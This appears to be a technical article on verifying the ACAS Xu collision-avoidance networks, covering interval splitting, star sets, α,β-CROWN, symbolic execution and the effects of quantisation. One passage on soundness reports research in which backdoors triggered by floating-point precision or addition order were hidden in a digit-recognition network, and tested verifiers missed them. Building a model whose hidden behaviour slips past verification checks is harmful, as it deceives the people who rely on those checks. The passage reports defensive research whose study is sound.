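Wang and colleagues prove that when every input range is cut into N equal parts, the possible error in the output bounds shrinks in proportion to 1/N. But finer cuts also create more boxes to check. Cutting each of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs into ten parts makes 10⁵ (100,000) boxes, which a computer can check quickly. A network that reads small images of handwritten digits has 784 inputs, one per pixel, so the same grid would have 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

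ReluVal cuts input ranges only where the bounds are too loose, instead of using a full grid. In an ACAS Xu network, each input strongly influences the result, so a few cuts can fix the state of many units. Selective cutting helps less with images, because halving the range of one pixel out of 784 barely changes the sums inside the network.

Another reason is that the networks have only five inputs. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive at a flat boundary in the input space, where the sum entering the unit is zero. By a standard counting formula, 50 such boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. Each piece corresponds to one combination of unit states, so most of the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) conceivable combinations cannot occur. In a space of 784 dimensions, by contrast, 512 boundaries can produce all 2⁵¹² combinations.

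Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on a digit-recognition network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 units. When every pixel could change by at most 1, ReluVal proved that the answer stayed the same for 956 of 1,000 test images. The number fell to 721 for changes of up to 2, and quickly approached zero as the permitted change grew. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on the units rather than the inputs.

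### Star sets: follow every path

Geometric path enumeration passes a whole set of inputs through the network at once, unit by unit. If a unit is active for part of the set and inactive for the rest, the method splits the set in two and continues with both parts. Each final set corresponds to one combination of active and inactive units, and the method checks whether any of these sets contains an output that violates the property. The answer is exact because the network is linear within each set.

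The method needs a compact way to describe these sets. *NNV*, by Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), describes a tool of the same name that uses star sets. A star set consists of all points

x = c + Gα, where α satisfies a list of linear inequalities P.

Here c is a fixed point, G is a matrix, α holds the variables, and P is the list of inequalities that α must satisfy. For an ACAS Xu network, α is the five inputs. When the set passes through a layer with weights W and biases b, c becomes Wc + b, G becomes WG, and P stays the same. A cut adds one inequality to P. The layers have 50 units each, but every inequality involves only five variables, which keeps the linear programs small.

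For the toy network, α is the pair (a, b), and P limits it to a square. The first unit's sum can be positive or negative, so the method cuts the square along its diagonal, a = b. The second unit needs no further cut, because it is always inactive in the triangle with a ≥ b and always active in the other. There are two paths, and the largest output on each is 1.

To find out whether a unit needs a cut, the basic method solves up to two linear programs, one for the smallest possible sum and one for the largest. A later tool, nnenum, avoids many of them. It carries one sample point along with each set. If the sample makes the unit active, nnenum only has to check whether the unit can also be inactive. The tool also keeps a rougher, slightly larger version of the set whose limits are quick to calculate. If those limits show that the unit has only one possible state, nnenum doesn't need a linear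 program.

With these and other improvements, nnenum settled each of the first four properties on all 45 networks in under ten minutes per case on a laptop. Checking property 2 on N₄,₂ meant following 484,555 paths, which took 11 minutes on one processor core and about 15 seconds on a 48-core server. Property 7, which Reluplex had left undecided, turned out to be false, but nnenum followed hundreds of millions of paths before finding a violation.

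Path enumeration does unnecessary work on easy properties. In property 1, the "clear of conflict" score usually stays far below the limit, so rough bounds are enough to prove the property, but path enumeration still follows every path. NNV therefore has a second mode that keeps one slightly enlarged set at each ReLU instead of splitting it. On property 3, this mode took 52 seconds for all 45 networks, compared with 1,371 seconds for the exact mode, but it left 16 networks undecided.

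### Branch and bound with linear bounds

α,β-CROWN, a well-known verifier, also starts with approximate bounds and splits only when they are too loose. The bounds are linear formulas. If the sum s entering a unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper formula is the straight line that touches the ReLU at both ends of the range. For the toy network, l = −1 and u = 1, so the two units are at most (p + 1)/2 and (q + 1)/2. Since q = −p, the p and q cancel when the bounds are added:

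y ≤ (p + 1)/2 + (q + 1)/2 = 1.

This proves the property without a single split. ReluVal needed four boxes because it had replaced both formulas by numbers, and numbers cannot cancel.

The lower bound depends on α, which can differ from unit to unit. If α is 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, the result is y ≥ p, which only guarantees y ≥ −1. If both units use the same α, p and q cancel again and the result is y ≥ 0, the best possible bound. α,β-CROWN improves these slopes step by step, much as training improves a network's weights.

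Good slopes are not always enough. A close relative of the toy network computes the larger of a and b as a + ReLU(b − a). Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, use it to show how linear bounds fall short. Its output never exceeds 1, but the upper line gives

a + (b − a + 1)/2 = (a + b + 1)/2,

which can be as large as 1.5. The verifier has to split. If the unit is inactive, the output is a, and if it is active, the output is b. Neither exceeds 1.

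Branch and bound organises such splits as a tree. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) describes the procedure in general terms. The root is the original question, and each branch assumes that one more unit is active or inactive. The verifier computes bounds for each branch and stops exploring it once the bounds prove the property there. The search ends when the verifier finds a counterexample or has no branches left.

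The β in the tool's name stands for a way to use the assumption behind a branch without a linear-programming solver. Take the toy network again, in the branch where a ≥ b. The second unit should be inactive, but the ranges of a and b alone only give b − a ≤ 1. In this branch, a − b is never negative, so adding β(a − b) for some β ≥ 0 can only raise the value:

b − a ≤ (b − a) + β(a − b) = (1 − β)(b − a).

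For β = 1, the right-hand side is zero, which proves that the unit is inactive. The tool improves β and the slopes together, step by step. This work consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics card can process many branches at once. The tool can also split on inputs instead of units, which suits ACAS Xu.

### How far the times fell

Comparing times from different papers is risky because the computers differ. Tran and colleagues ran several tools on the same machine with four processor cores, on properties 3 and 4 for all 45 networks:

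| Method | Property 3, total | Property 4, total | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 28,454 seconds | 11,880 seconds | none |
| Marabou | 19,466 seconds | 8,470 seconds | none |
| NNV, exact | 1,371 seconds | 470 seconds | none |
| ReluVal | 416 seconds | 27 seconds | none |
| NNV, approximate | 52 seconds | 19 seconds | 16 and 13 networks |

Every exact tool finds that each property holds on 42 networks and fails on 3. The failures must be on N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉, since Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, had already proved both properties on the other 42.

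The ReluVal times are much shorter than those Wang and colleagues published two years earlier, which were 19,019 seconds for property 3 and 442 seconds for property 4, on only 42 networks. A newer version of the program or a different way of counting time across cores might explain the gap. The gap is larger than many of the differences between tools, so a ranking based on a single paper deserves some caution.

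In 2017, Reluplex took 88 minutes on average for each pair it settled, about 45 times the average time limit of 116 seconds in VNN-COMP 2026. The comparison is rough because a tool may finish well before the limit and newer hardware accounts for some of the progress.

### Choosing better splits

Recent research on ACAS Xu focuses on reducing the number of splits. Hjort and Rezine noticed that splitting one input at a time can fail completely, even on the tiny network that computes the larger of a and b. Near the corner where both inputs are 1, every box contains points on both sides of the diagonal a = b, so the unit's state remains undetermined and the upper bound stays slightly above 1, no matter how small the box is. A single split along the diagonal would determine the unit's state on each side.

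Their tool, DCut, makes such cuts by picking a unit whose state is still undecided and using the linear bounds on the unit's sum to place the cut. In the first hidden layer, the sum is an exact formula in the inputs, so one cut separates the active side from the inactive side. In later layers, the sum has separate lower and upper linear bounds, so DCut can create one part where the unit is certainly active, one where it is certainly inactive, and a strip between them where its state is still undecided. DCut then rotates the coordinates to make the cut parallel to an axis, so it can use ordinary interval methods again.

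DCut examined fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of cases. On one instance of property 3, it examined 64 subproblems, compared with 33,000 for ReluVal, and on one instance of property 1 it examined 17,532, compared with 621,592. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because each cut requires solving linear programs. About 91% of runs finished in under ten seconds.

The diagonal cuts may not be the only reason DCut creates fewer subproblems than ReluVal. DCut also uses tighter linear bounds and keeps bounds from earlier steps, and the experiments do not separate these effects. Hjort and Rezine compared DCut only with ReluVal, a tool from 2018, and suggest combining their cuts with α,β-CROWN or Marabou.

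Swisa and Katz instead trained a small neural network to choose which unit Marabou splits and which of the unit's two states it examines first. The network receives the current bounds and some facts about the search. It began by imitating existing rules and then improved through trial and error, with a penalty for choices that led to many further splits. Training used about 5% of the queries and took two hours.

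They compared it with three fixed rules. Polarity prioritises units whose range is most evenly balanced around zero, BaBSR estimates which split would improve the bounds most, and Pseudo-Impact prioritises units whose earlier splits helped. The first test used properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and the second used local robustness queries on N₁,₁. Each query had a one-hour limit on a single processor, and the averages count an unfinished query as one hour.

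| Rule | Properties 1–4: solved of 170 | Average time | Robustness: solved of 2,970 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 seconds | 2,848 | 328 seconds |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 seconds | 2,794 | 377 seconds |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 seconds | 2,826 | 349 seconds |
| Pseudo-Impact | 107 | 1,347 seconds | 2,407 | 750 seconds |

The learned rule was slightly faster in both tests than polarity, the fastest fixed rule. It cut the average time by 10% on the four properties and by 6% on the robustness queries. At those rates, it takes about 90 property queries or 350 robustness queries to save the two hours spent on training. Even with the learned rule, Marabou left 23 of the 170 property queries unfinished after an hour on one processor.

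## What happens when a neural network is executed symbolically?

Unlike Reluplex, ReluVal and the other specialised verifiers, a symbolic execution engine works on programs in general and has no built-in rules for ReLUs. Someone first has to write the network as a program. For an ACAS Xu network, this is a simple program of multiplications, additions and 300 if-statements, one per ReLU. The 300 branches make it difficult to execute symbolically, even though it has no loops, pointers or calls to outside code, which are all common obstacles.

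### Forking and merging

Researchers introduced symbolic execution in the mid-1970s to find out whether any input can make a program violate a property. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, describe the state that an engine keeps for each path through the program. It has three parts:

- the next statement to run
- the symbolic store, which gives the value of each variable as an expression in the unknown inputs
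- the path condition, which lists what must be true of the inputs for the program to have reached this statement

An assignment updates the store. At an if-statement, the engine forks the state into two copies, adds the condition to one copy's path condition and its negation to the other's, and continues with each separately. An SMT solver checks whether any input satisfies a path condition. If none does, the engine drops the path as infeasible.

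As a program, the toy network y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) looks like this:

```
p = a − b
if p > 0 then r = p else r = 0
q = b − a
if q > 0 then s = q else s = 0
y = r + s
```

The run starts with the property's region as its path condition, so a and b both lie between 0 and 1. The first if-statement produces one state with a > b and r = a − b, and another with a ≤ b and r = 0. The second if-statement forks both of these, which gives four paths, one for each activation pattern (the record of which units are active):

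| First unit | Second unit | Path condition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | a > b and b > a | none, because no input meets the condition |
| active | inactive | a > b | y = a − b |
| inactive | active | b > a | y = b − a |
| inactive | inactive | a = b | y = 0 |

To prove that y never exceeds 1, the engine uses the solver to search each of the three feasible paths for an input that meets the path condition and gives y > 1. No path has such an input, so the property holds. The last path covers only the diagonal a = b. The star-set method includes this diagonal in both triangles, so it counted two paths instead of three.

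Dropping the infeasible path early saves work, because every continuation of an infeasible path is also infeasible. If the engine kept the path, the answer would still be correct, since the final query would contain the contradiction a > b and b > a, and the solver would reject it.

The engine can also merge states. After the first if-statement, both copies are about to run the same line and differ only in r. The merged state stores

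r = ite(a > b, a − b, 0),

where ite(c, u, v) stands for "u if c is true, otherwise v". The two path conditions combine into "a > b or a ≤ b", which is always true and therefore disappears. Merging again after the second if-statement leaves a single state with

y = ite(a > b, a − b, 0) + ite(b > a, b − a, 0),

and a single query, which asks for an input in the region with y > 1.

Merging is exact, as Baldoni and colleagues point out, whereas interval bounds lose information. But the merged formula no longer lists the cases separately, so the solver has to determine that a > b and b > a cannot both be true. The forking engine had already ruled out that combination before the final query.

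### How many paths does an ACAS Xu network have?

Geometry rules out most of the 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns that an ACAS Xu network has on paper. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the formula behind the earlier figure of 2,369,936 pieces for the first hidden layer. In general, n flat boundaries cut a d-dimensional space into at most

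C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things out of n. For 50 units and five inputs, the sum is 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760.

Within one of these pieces, the state of every first-layer unit is fixed, so the sums that enter the second layer are again linear formulas in the five inputs. The second layer's boundaries are therefore flat inside each piece and bend only where they cross into another. They can cut each piece into at most 2,369,936 smaller ones, and the same holds for every later layer. Six layers can therefore produce at most 2,369,936⁶ pieces, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸.

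Serra and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, but it makes no difference for ACAS Xu. It can improve on the simple product only if some layer has fewer than twice as many units as the network has inputs, and the ACAS Xu layers have ten times as many units as inputs.

The upper bound on the number of paths is still loose, even for very small networks. In *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, Schlüter and Nolte (2022) work through an example with two inputs and hidden layers of four and three units. The seven units have 128 possible activation patterns, and the product formula lowers this bound to 11 × 7 = 77. Removing infeasible paths produces a tree with 13 leaves.

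*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives a better estimate for ordinary networks. For networks with random initial weights, it shows that the average number of patterns is bounded by the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of depth. For ACAS Xu, this bound is 300⁵, or about 2.4 × 10¹². In the paper's experiments, the bound also held during training, but because it applies to the average, it doesn't guarantee anything about any one of the 45 networks.

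The paths that matter for a property are only those that some input in its region can take. Here the counts from path-enumerating tools are far lower:

| What the number counts | Number |
|---|---|
| All combinations of 300 units | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Ceiling for six layers of 50 units and five inputs | 1.8 × 10³⁸ |
| Hanin and Rolnick's bound on the average at random weights | 2.4 × 10¹² |
| Paths followed for property 7 (full input range) before a violation turned up | hundreds of millions |
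| Paths for property 2 on N₄,₂ | 484,555 |
| Paths for property 9 on N₃,₃ | 338,600 |

The 484,555 paths are about as many as 19 independent forks would produce (2¹⁹ is 524,288). On one processor core, nnenum took about 1.4 milliseconds per path, so path enumeration can succeed on these networks with the right data structure.

The number of inputs is an exponent in Hanin and Rolnick's bound, so fixing some of the inputs greatly reduces it. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, compute the exact linear pieces of a network on a two-dimensional slice of its input space. With two free inputs, the upper limit on the number of pieces for a network of ACAS Xu's size falls from 1.8 × 10³⁸ to 4.3 × 10¹⁸, and the square of its 300 neurons is only 90,000. On an aircraft collision avoidance network, their method drew the exact boundaries between advisories in seconds.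 The plot showed a band of positions behind and to the left of the ownship where the network advises "weak left", which would turn the ownship towards the intruder. A slice like this can reveal faults, but it cannot prove any of the ten properties, because each covers a region of at least four dimensions.

### Many small states or one large formula

Along a single path, the symbolic store stays small. As Schlüter and Nolte explain, every layer is linear once the states of its units are fixed, so the engine can combine the layers and store one matrix and one vector. For an ACAS Xu network, that means 50 rows of five coefficients and a constant, or 300 numbers, at any depth. A complete path condition adds at most 300 inequalities in the five inputs. (This only works if every step is exactly linear, so rounding between layers would break it.)

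This is almost exactly a star set. The matrix and the vector are the symbolic store, and the list of inequalities is the path condition. nnenum also carries a sample point, which has a counterpart in program analysis called concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic"). A concolic engine runs the program on an actual input alongside the symbolic run. The side of each branch that this input takes must be feasible, so the engine needs no solver query for that side.

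Merging avoids the many paths but produces a single formula with 300 nested conditionals. The solver still has to search through the possible combinations, and general solvers did badly at this in Katz and colleagues' 2017 comparison with Reluplex.

The size of the merged formula depends on whether it shares subterms, that is, stores each intermediate value once and refers to it by name. The term ite(a − b > 0, a − b, 0) contains a − b twice, in the condition and in the result. If p stands for a − b, the term becomes ite(p > 0, p, 0), and the subtraction appears only once. One extra subtraction is harmless, but in a deep network the repeated terms contain repeated terms themselves, so a formula without sharing can become much larger.

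A first-layer unit in an ACAS Xu network multiplies five inputs by weights. Written out in full, its conditional contains this sum twice, so it has ten multiplications. The sum for a second-layer unit has 50 multiplications of its own and 50 first-layer terms with ten each, which makes 550, and the conditional doubles this to 1,100. Each further hidden layer multiplies the number by about 100:

| Term for one unit in | Multiplications with sharing | Multiplications written out in full |
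|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Hidden layer 2 | 300 | 1,100 |
| Hidden layer 3 | 2,800 | 110,100 |
| Hidden layer 4 | 5,300 | 11 million |
| Hidden layer 5 | 7,800 | 1.1 billion |
| Hidden layer 6 | 10,300 | 110 billion |
| Output (one score) | 12,800 | 5.5 trillion |

Written out in full at one byte per multiplication, the formula for a single score would take up 5.5 terabytes. A solver with a built-in max function would not need to repeat the sum inside each conditional, but the formula would still contain 94 billion multiplications. If repeated subexpressions are stored once and shared, the formula for all five scores has 13,000 multiplications, the same number as the network. An engine that merges states must therefore preserve sharing at every step, including when it substitutes one expression into another or passes the formula to a solver.

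Most engines merge some states and keep others separate. Baldoni and colleagues describe two rules for choosing which to merge, and the rules lead to opposite results on a ReLU network. One rule, query count estimation, merges two states only if the variables in which they differ will rarely appear in later branch conditions. In an ACAS Xu network, the output of a first-layer unit feeds into all 50 sums of the next layer and through them can affect all 250 later branch conditions, so an engine following this rule should almost never merge. The other rule, from a technique called Veritesting, merges states within any stretch of code that has no hard-to-analyse statements, such as system calls. The whole network is such a stretch, so the engine would merge everything into one formula.

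Newer work on ordinary programs has not removed this dilemma. *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (2023) gives an example of a loop whose number of states grows in proportion to a parameter m, while the formula produced by merging them grows at least as fast as m². The paper's method avoids some of this growth by merging states whose path conditions share a regular pattern. Loops tend to produce such patterns because they repeat the same code. Trained weights have no obvious regularity, so the method may not transfer to neural networks. According to *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), merging and pruning make it feasible to analyze larger programs but do not solve path explosion, and constraint solving remains the main bottleneck.

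### Experiments on small networks

*Neural Network Verification with DSE*, by Böing, Howar and colleagues, compares the two approaches directly. It uses dynamic symbolic execution (DSE) to list all of a network's feasible paths, then checks a property on each path separately.

Their first network had 19 ReLUs and therefore 524,288 possible paths. Listing every path before checking any path conditions proved impractical, even for a network this small. Checking after each layer worked much better, because ruling out an infeasible partial path also rules out every path that continues from it. Running these checks in parallel worked best of the strategies they tried.

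For the second network, with 38 ReLUs, MathSAT and Z3 were also given the whole problem as one formula. MathSAT, which specialises in linear arithmetic, solved it in 43 minutes, while Z3 needed more than five days. Listing the feasible paths took 15 hours, and checking the property on them took another 5 minutes and 25 seconds. The path method took about 20 times as long as MathSAT but less than an eighth of Z3's time, so the choice of solver mattered more than the choice between forking and merging. Part of the path method's advantage over Z3 may come from the hardware, because the server had 72 processors and parallel enumeration can use many of them at once.

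Böing and colleagues argue that the list of paths is worthwhile when several properties concern the same network, since the 15 hours are spent only once. If every property took as long as the one they tested, the path method would overtake MathSAT at about 24 properties. No ACAS Xu network has more than five of the ten standard properties. A reusable list would also have to cover the input regions of all the properties, and a list for the full input range could contain hundreds of millions of paths or more. Böing and colleagues describe their implementation as very unoptimised, so a better one would overtake MathSAT after fewer properties.

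The tool DeepCheck avoids the explosion in the number of paths by following only one. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) applies it to a network that recognises handwritten digits with 92% accuracy. The network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, followed by four layers of ten units. DeepCheck runs the network on an actual image and records which units are active. It then makes one or two pixels symbolic, keeps the others fixed, and uses Z3 to search for new pixel values that leave every unit in the same state but change the network's classification.

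Gopinath and colleagues report that even with one symbolic pixel, a path condition built by an ordinary engine can strain a modern SMT solver. Each ReLU contributes an inequality of the form B + CX > 0 or B + CX ≤ 0, where X is the unknown pixel value and B and C are constants, so the path condition only confines X to an interval. But the solver has to parse and simplify a long expression before it reaches these inequalities. DeepCheck avoids this by keeping a list of coefficients for each unit and updating it as the network runs. The same simplification keeps Schlüter and Nolte's store small.

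The experiment covered ten training images, one for each digit. Every image had at least one pixel that could change the network's answer if altered. The number ranged from one pixel for the digits 2, 3 and 6 to 47 for the digit 7, for a total of 126 out of 7,840 pixels. Gopinath and colleagues also ranked the pixels by importance, multiplying each pixel's coefficient in the winning score by its value. For the digit 3, the only vulnerable pixel ranked 21st, whereas a scan from the top left corner of the image took 346 attempts to find it. They also searched the 741 pairs among the 39 most important pixels of each image and found between 48 and 651 pairs that could change the answer.

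DeepCheck searches for counterexamples along the path that one image takes through the network. If it finds none, the network may still be vulnerable, because a change that switches even one unit on or off puts the image on a different path, which DeepCheck doesn't examine. To prove an ACAS Xu property this way, an engine would have to repeat the process for every path in the property's input region, which means 484,555 times for property 2 on N₄,₂.

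Schlüter and Nolte conclude that complete symbolic execution is "almost always infeasible" for networks of practical interest, though they note that a restricted input region can have far fewer paths. They recommend partial execution, in which the engine stops on some paths before the end. They use a decision tree whose leaves can correspond to different depths of the network. Each leaf stores its matrix and vector along with the number of the next statement, so the engine can resume any path.

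A proof still has to account for the paths the engine leaves unfinished. Schlüter and Nolte point to abstract interpretation, a family of methods that compute a slightly enlarged set of possible outputs. If that set satisfies the property, the engine can discard the unfinished path and all the paths that would branch from it. Branch and bound does the same in α,β-CROWN, where linear bounds settle most branches long before all the units are fixed. A general-purpose engine lacks such bounds unless someone adds them.

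## What does quantising the networks change?

A symbolic execution engine can summarise each path through an ACAS Xu network with one matrix and one vector because every step along the path is exactly linear. This stops working when the network computes with fixed-width integers, as networks on small, cheap chips often do, because the network then has to round its intermediate values, and rounding is not linear.

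Quantising a number means replacing it with a nearby value from a short list, such as the 256 values that eight bits can represent. Engineers can quantise a network's weights, its activations (the numbers that units pass to the next layer) or its inputs.

Quantising only the weights makes little difference to a verifier. The weights change slightly, so proofs about the original network no longer apply. But the quantised network is still a ReLU network over the real numbers, and the specialised tools can analyse it as before. At one byte per parameter, the 45 networks would take up 0.6 MB instead of 2.4 MB.

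Quantising only the inputs makes the number of possible inputs finite. Bak and Tran used this when they rounded the aircraft's position and speed. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes putting a rounding step in front of an ACAS Xu network and running the network on every rounded input. If the check runs the same code as the aircraft, floating-point errors cannot invalidate the result.

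The number of points to check depends on how fine the grid is. With eight bits per input, spread evenly over the scaled range, the region for property 3 contains only 13,005 points, which a computer can check almost instantly. With sixteen bits, it contains about 3 × 10¹⁶. But the eight-bit grid is very coarse. Its distance values are 235 feet apart, so only one falls within the 300-foot range that the property covers.

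Quantising the activations breaks the linear methods because it puts a rounding step between one layer and the next. A fully quantised network uses integers throughout.

### One unit in integers

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, define a quantised unit in three steps:

s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

r = ⌊s / 2ᵏ⌋

y = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, r))

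The unit adds up its weighted inputs and its bias, divides by a power of two and rounds down, then clamps the result to a fixed range. Suppose a unit has inputs 100 and 25, weights 37 and −90, a bias of 12, and k = N = 7. Then

37 × 100 − 90 × 25 + 12 = 1,462,

1,462 / 128 ≈ 11.42, which rounds down to 11,

and 11 already lies between 0 and 127, so the unit outputs 11.

These integers stand for fractions. If the inputs and weights are in steps of 1/128, an input of 100 stands for about 0.78. The product of two such numbers is in steps of 1/16,384, and dividing by 128 returns it to the original scale. The exact sum is 1,462/16,384, or about 0.0892, but the unit passes on 11/128, or about 0.0859. Rounding can lose almost 1/128 at every unit.

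Other definitions of quantisation give different results. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) replaces every multiplication in the network's C code with a fixed-point version, so each product has to fit the format before the unit adds the products together. If each product rounds down, 3,700 becomes 28, −2,250 becomes −18, the bias becomes 0, and the unit outputs 10 instead of 11.

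In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) add the bias after the division. Their formula rounds towards zero, but the bit shift in their solver encoding rounds down. For a sum of −200, the formula gives −1 and the shift gives −2, so a unit with a bias of 5 would output 4 or 3. A specification for a quantised ACAS Xu network therefore has to state the rounding rule and when to apply it.

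The output layer also needs its own rule, because it has to keep negative values. Scaling the scores subtracts a mean, so some of them are negative. If the output layer clamped at zero like the earlier layers, all the negative scores would tie for lowest and the network could no longer choose between those advisories.

### Why a proof over the real numbers is not enough

Rounding errors inside a verifier can produce wrong answers, as they did when Reluplex analysed property 2. The deployed network also rounds, so even a verifier that calculates perfectly may be analysing a different function from the one the computer runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if it correctly bounds the output of the deployed network. They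 prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness.

Their argument depends on the order of additions. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Adding 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ in that order gives 0, while adding 2²⁴, −2²⁴ and 1 gives 1. The order can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of inputs the computer processes at once.

Szász and colleagues hid sums like this in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Depending on the result of the sum, the network either worked normally or gave wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The researchers then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, a close relative of α,β-CROWN. Every configuration missed a backdoor that depended on precision, and every one missed the hardest of three backdoors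 that depended on the order of additions. (That last backdoor never went off in any of the eight environments they tried, though nothing rules it out in others.)

Nobody has reported a backdoor in the ACAS Xu networks, and ordinary floating-point errors are probably tiny compared with most differences between their scores. A proof over the real numbers is mainly at risk of failing in floating point when the property holds by a very thin margin. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, present an efficient search for such cases and use it to show that two verifiers are unsound.

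With short integers, the rounding is much coarser and thin margins are not the only concern. Sena and colleagues give the example

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂),

with the requirement that the output be at least 2.7 at x₁ = 0.749 and x₂ = 0.498. Over the real numbers, the output is 2.745 and the requirement holds. With six fractional bits, Sena and colleagues report 2.6867, which violates it. The exact value is probably 172/64 = 2.6875, since every number in this format is a multiple of 1/64 and cutting off the extra digits of both inputs gives this result. Rounding the inputs to the nearest multiple instead gives 2.75, and the requirement holds again. The weights are whole numbers and lose nothing, so the verdict depends entirely on how the inputs are rounded.

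More bits do not always bring the result closer to the real-valued one. Giacobbe and colleagues point out that 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. A requirement that the number be at least 0.3 would therefore hold with one or three bits but fail with two. They construct a small network whose robustness changes in the same way, so a proof for one bit width does not apply to a wider or narrower one.

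They also measured how often this matters in practice, on a digit-recognition network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. For each test image, they checked whether changing every pixel by at most 1 or 2 could make the network misclassify it. They used Reluplex for the real-valued network and an exact integer method for the quantised ones. The table covers the 244 images for which every method finished.

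| Bits | Images classified correctly | Robust over the reals, not when quantised | Robust when quantised, not over the reals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Most of the 25% disagreement at six bits comes from lost accuracy, since the six-bit network misclassified more than a quarter of the unperturbed images. At nine and ten bits, the real-valued and quantised networks disagree on only one image in each direction. Even then, about a fifth of the attacks that worked on the real-valued network failed on the quantised one, so a counterexample also needs checking on the quantised network.

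Quantisation can also change a network's worst case while barely changing its average accuracy. In another experiment, Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and searched for the largest difference in predicted score between two students who differed only in gender. The largest difference was 15 points with ten bits and 22 with six, while the average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points throughout. Averages over simulated encounters could miss a similar change in an ACAS Xu network.

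One alternative is to verify the floating-point program itself, with tools made for ordinary software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such tools on 912 programs, from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest. About one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

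Unlike floating-point addition, integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as the registers are wide enough. A quantised network therefore computes the same function on every machine that follows its rounding rule. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness because its rounding error has a known bound. Such a bound can sometimes extend a proof about the real-valued network to the integer network, if the property holds by a wide enough margin.

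### What rounding takes away

Knowing which units are active reduces the verification of a real-valued network to a linear program, but leaves much more work in a quantised one. In the worked example, the output rises in 128 flat steps as the sum s goes from 0 to 16,383, so 128 outputs are still possible even when the unit is known to be active and below its upper limit. Henzinger and colleagues note that these steps make methods based on linear programming extremely inefficient.

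It is possible to keep the conditions linear by treating the output y as a separate whole number that satisfies

128y ≤ s ≤ 128y + 127.

But the result is an integer linear program, with up to 300 whole-number unknowns for the hidden units of an ACAS Xu network. This is harder to solve. Ordinary linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, whereas programs that mix whole and real numbers are NP-complete, as Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) recall in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*.

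With the upper clamp, each unit can be at zero, between its limits or at its maximum, which gives 3³⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁴³) conceivable combinations instead of 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰). Many networks may rarely reach the upper limit, but a verifier has to prove that a unit cannot reach it before ignoring that case.

Rounding also interferes with the cancellation that made linear bounds effective on the toy network, where the proof relied on p and q adding up to exactly zero. If an earlier layer computes them by dividing 1,450 and −1,450 by 128 and rounding down, the results are 11 and −12, which add up to −1. A weight of 90 in the next layer turns this into an error of 90, or about 0.7 of a step after the next division. Linear bounds can still be sound if they allow for such errors, but the allowance grows with each layer.

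A symbolic execution engine cannot multiply two layers' matrices together with a rounding step between them. By the last layer, each score is built from nested rounded sums, and the engine has to keep every sum and rounding step in its formula.

### A formula with millions of clauses

Henzinger, Giacobbe, Sena and their colleagues all use SMT solvers that work on bit vectors, which are binary numbers of fixed length. When simpler methods fail, such a solver can translate the arithmetic into a Boolean formula for a SAT solver, a technique called bit-blasting. The proof assistant Lean has a tactic that does the same.

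The size of that formula is easy to estimate. A circuit that adds two binary numbers uses one full adder for each bit position. Each full adder takes one bit from each number and a carry from the previous position, and produces a sum bit and a new carry. The SAT solver needs the circuit as a list of clauses, each an "or" of variables and negated variables.

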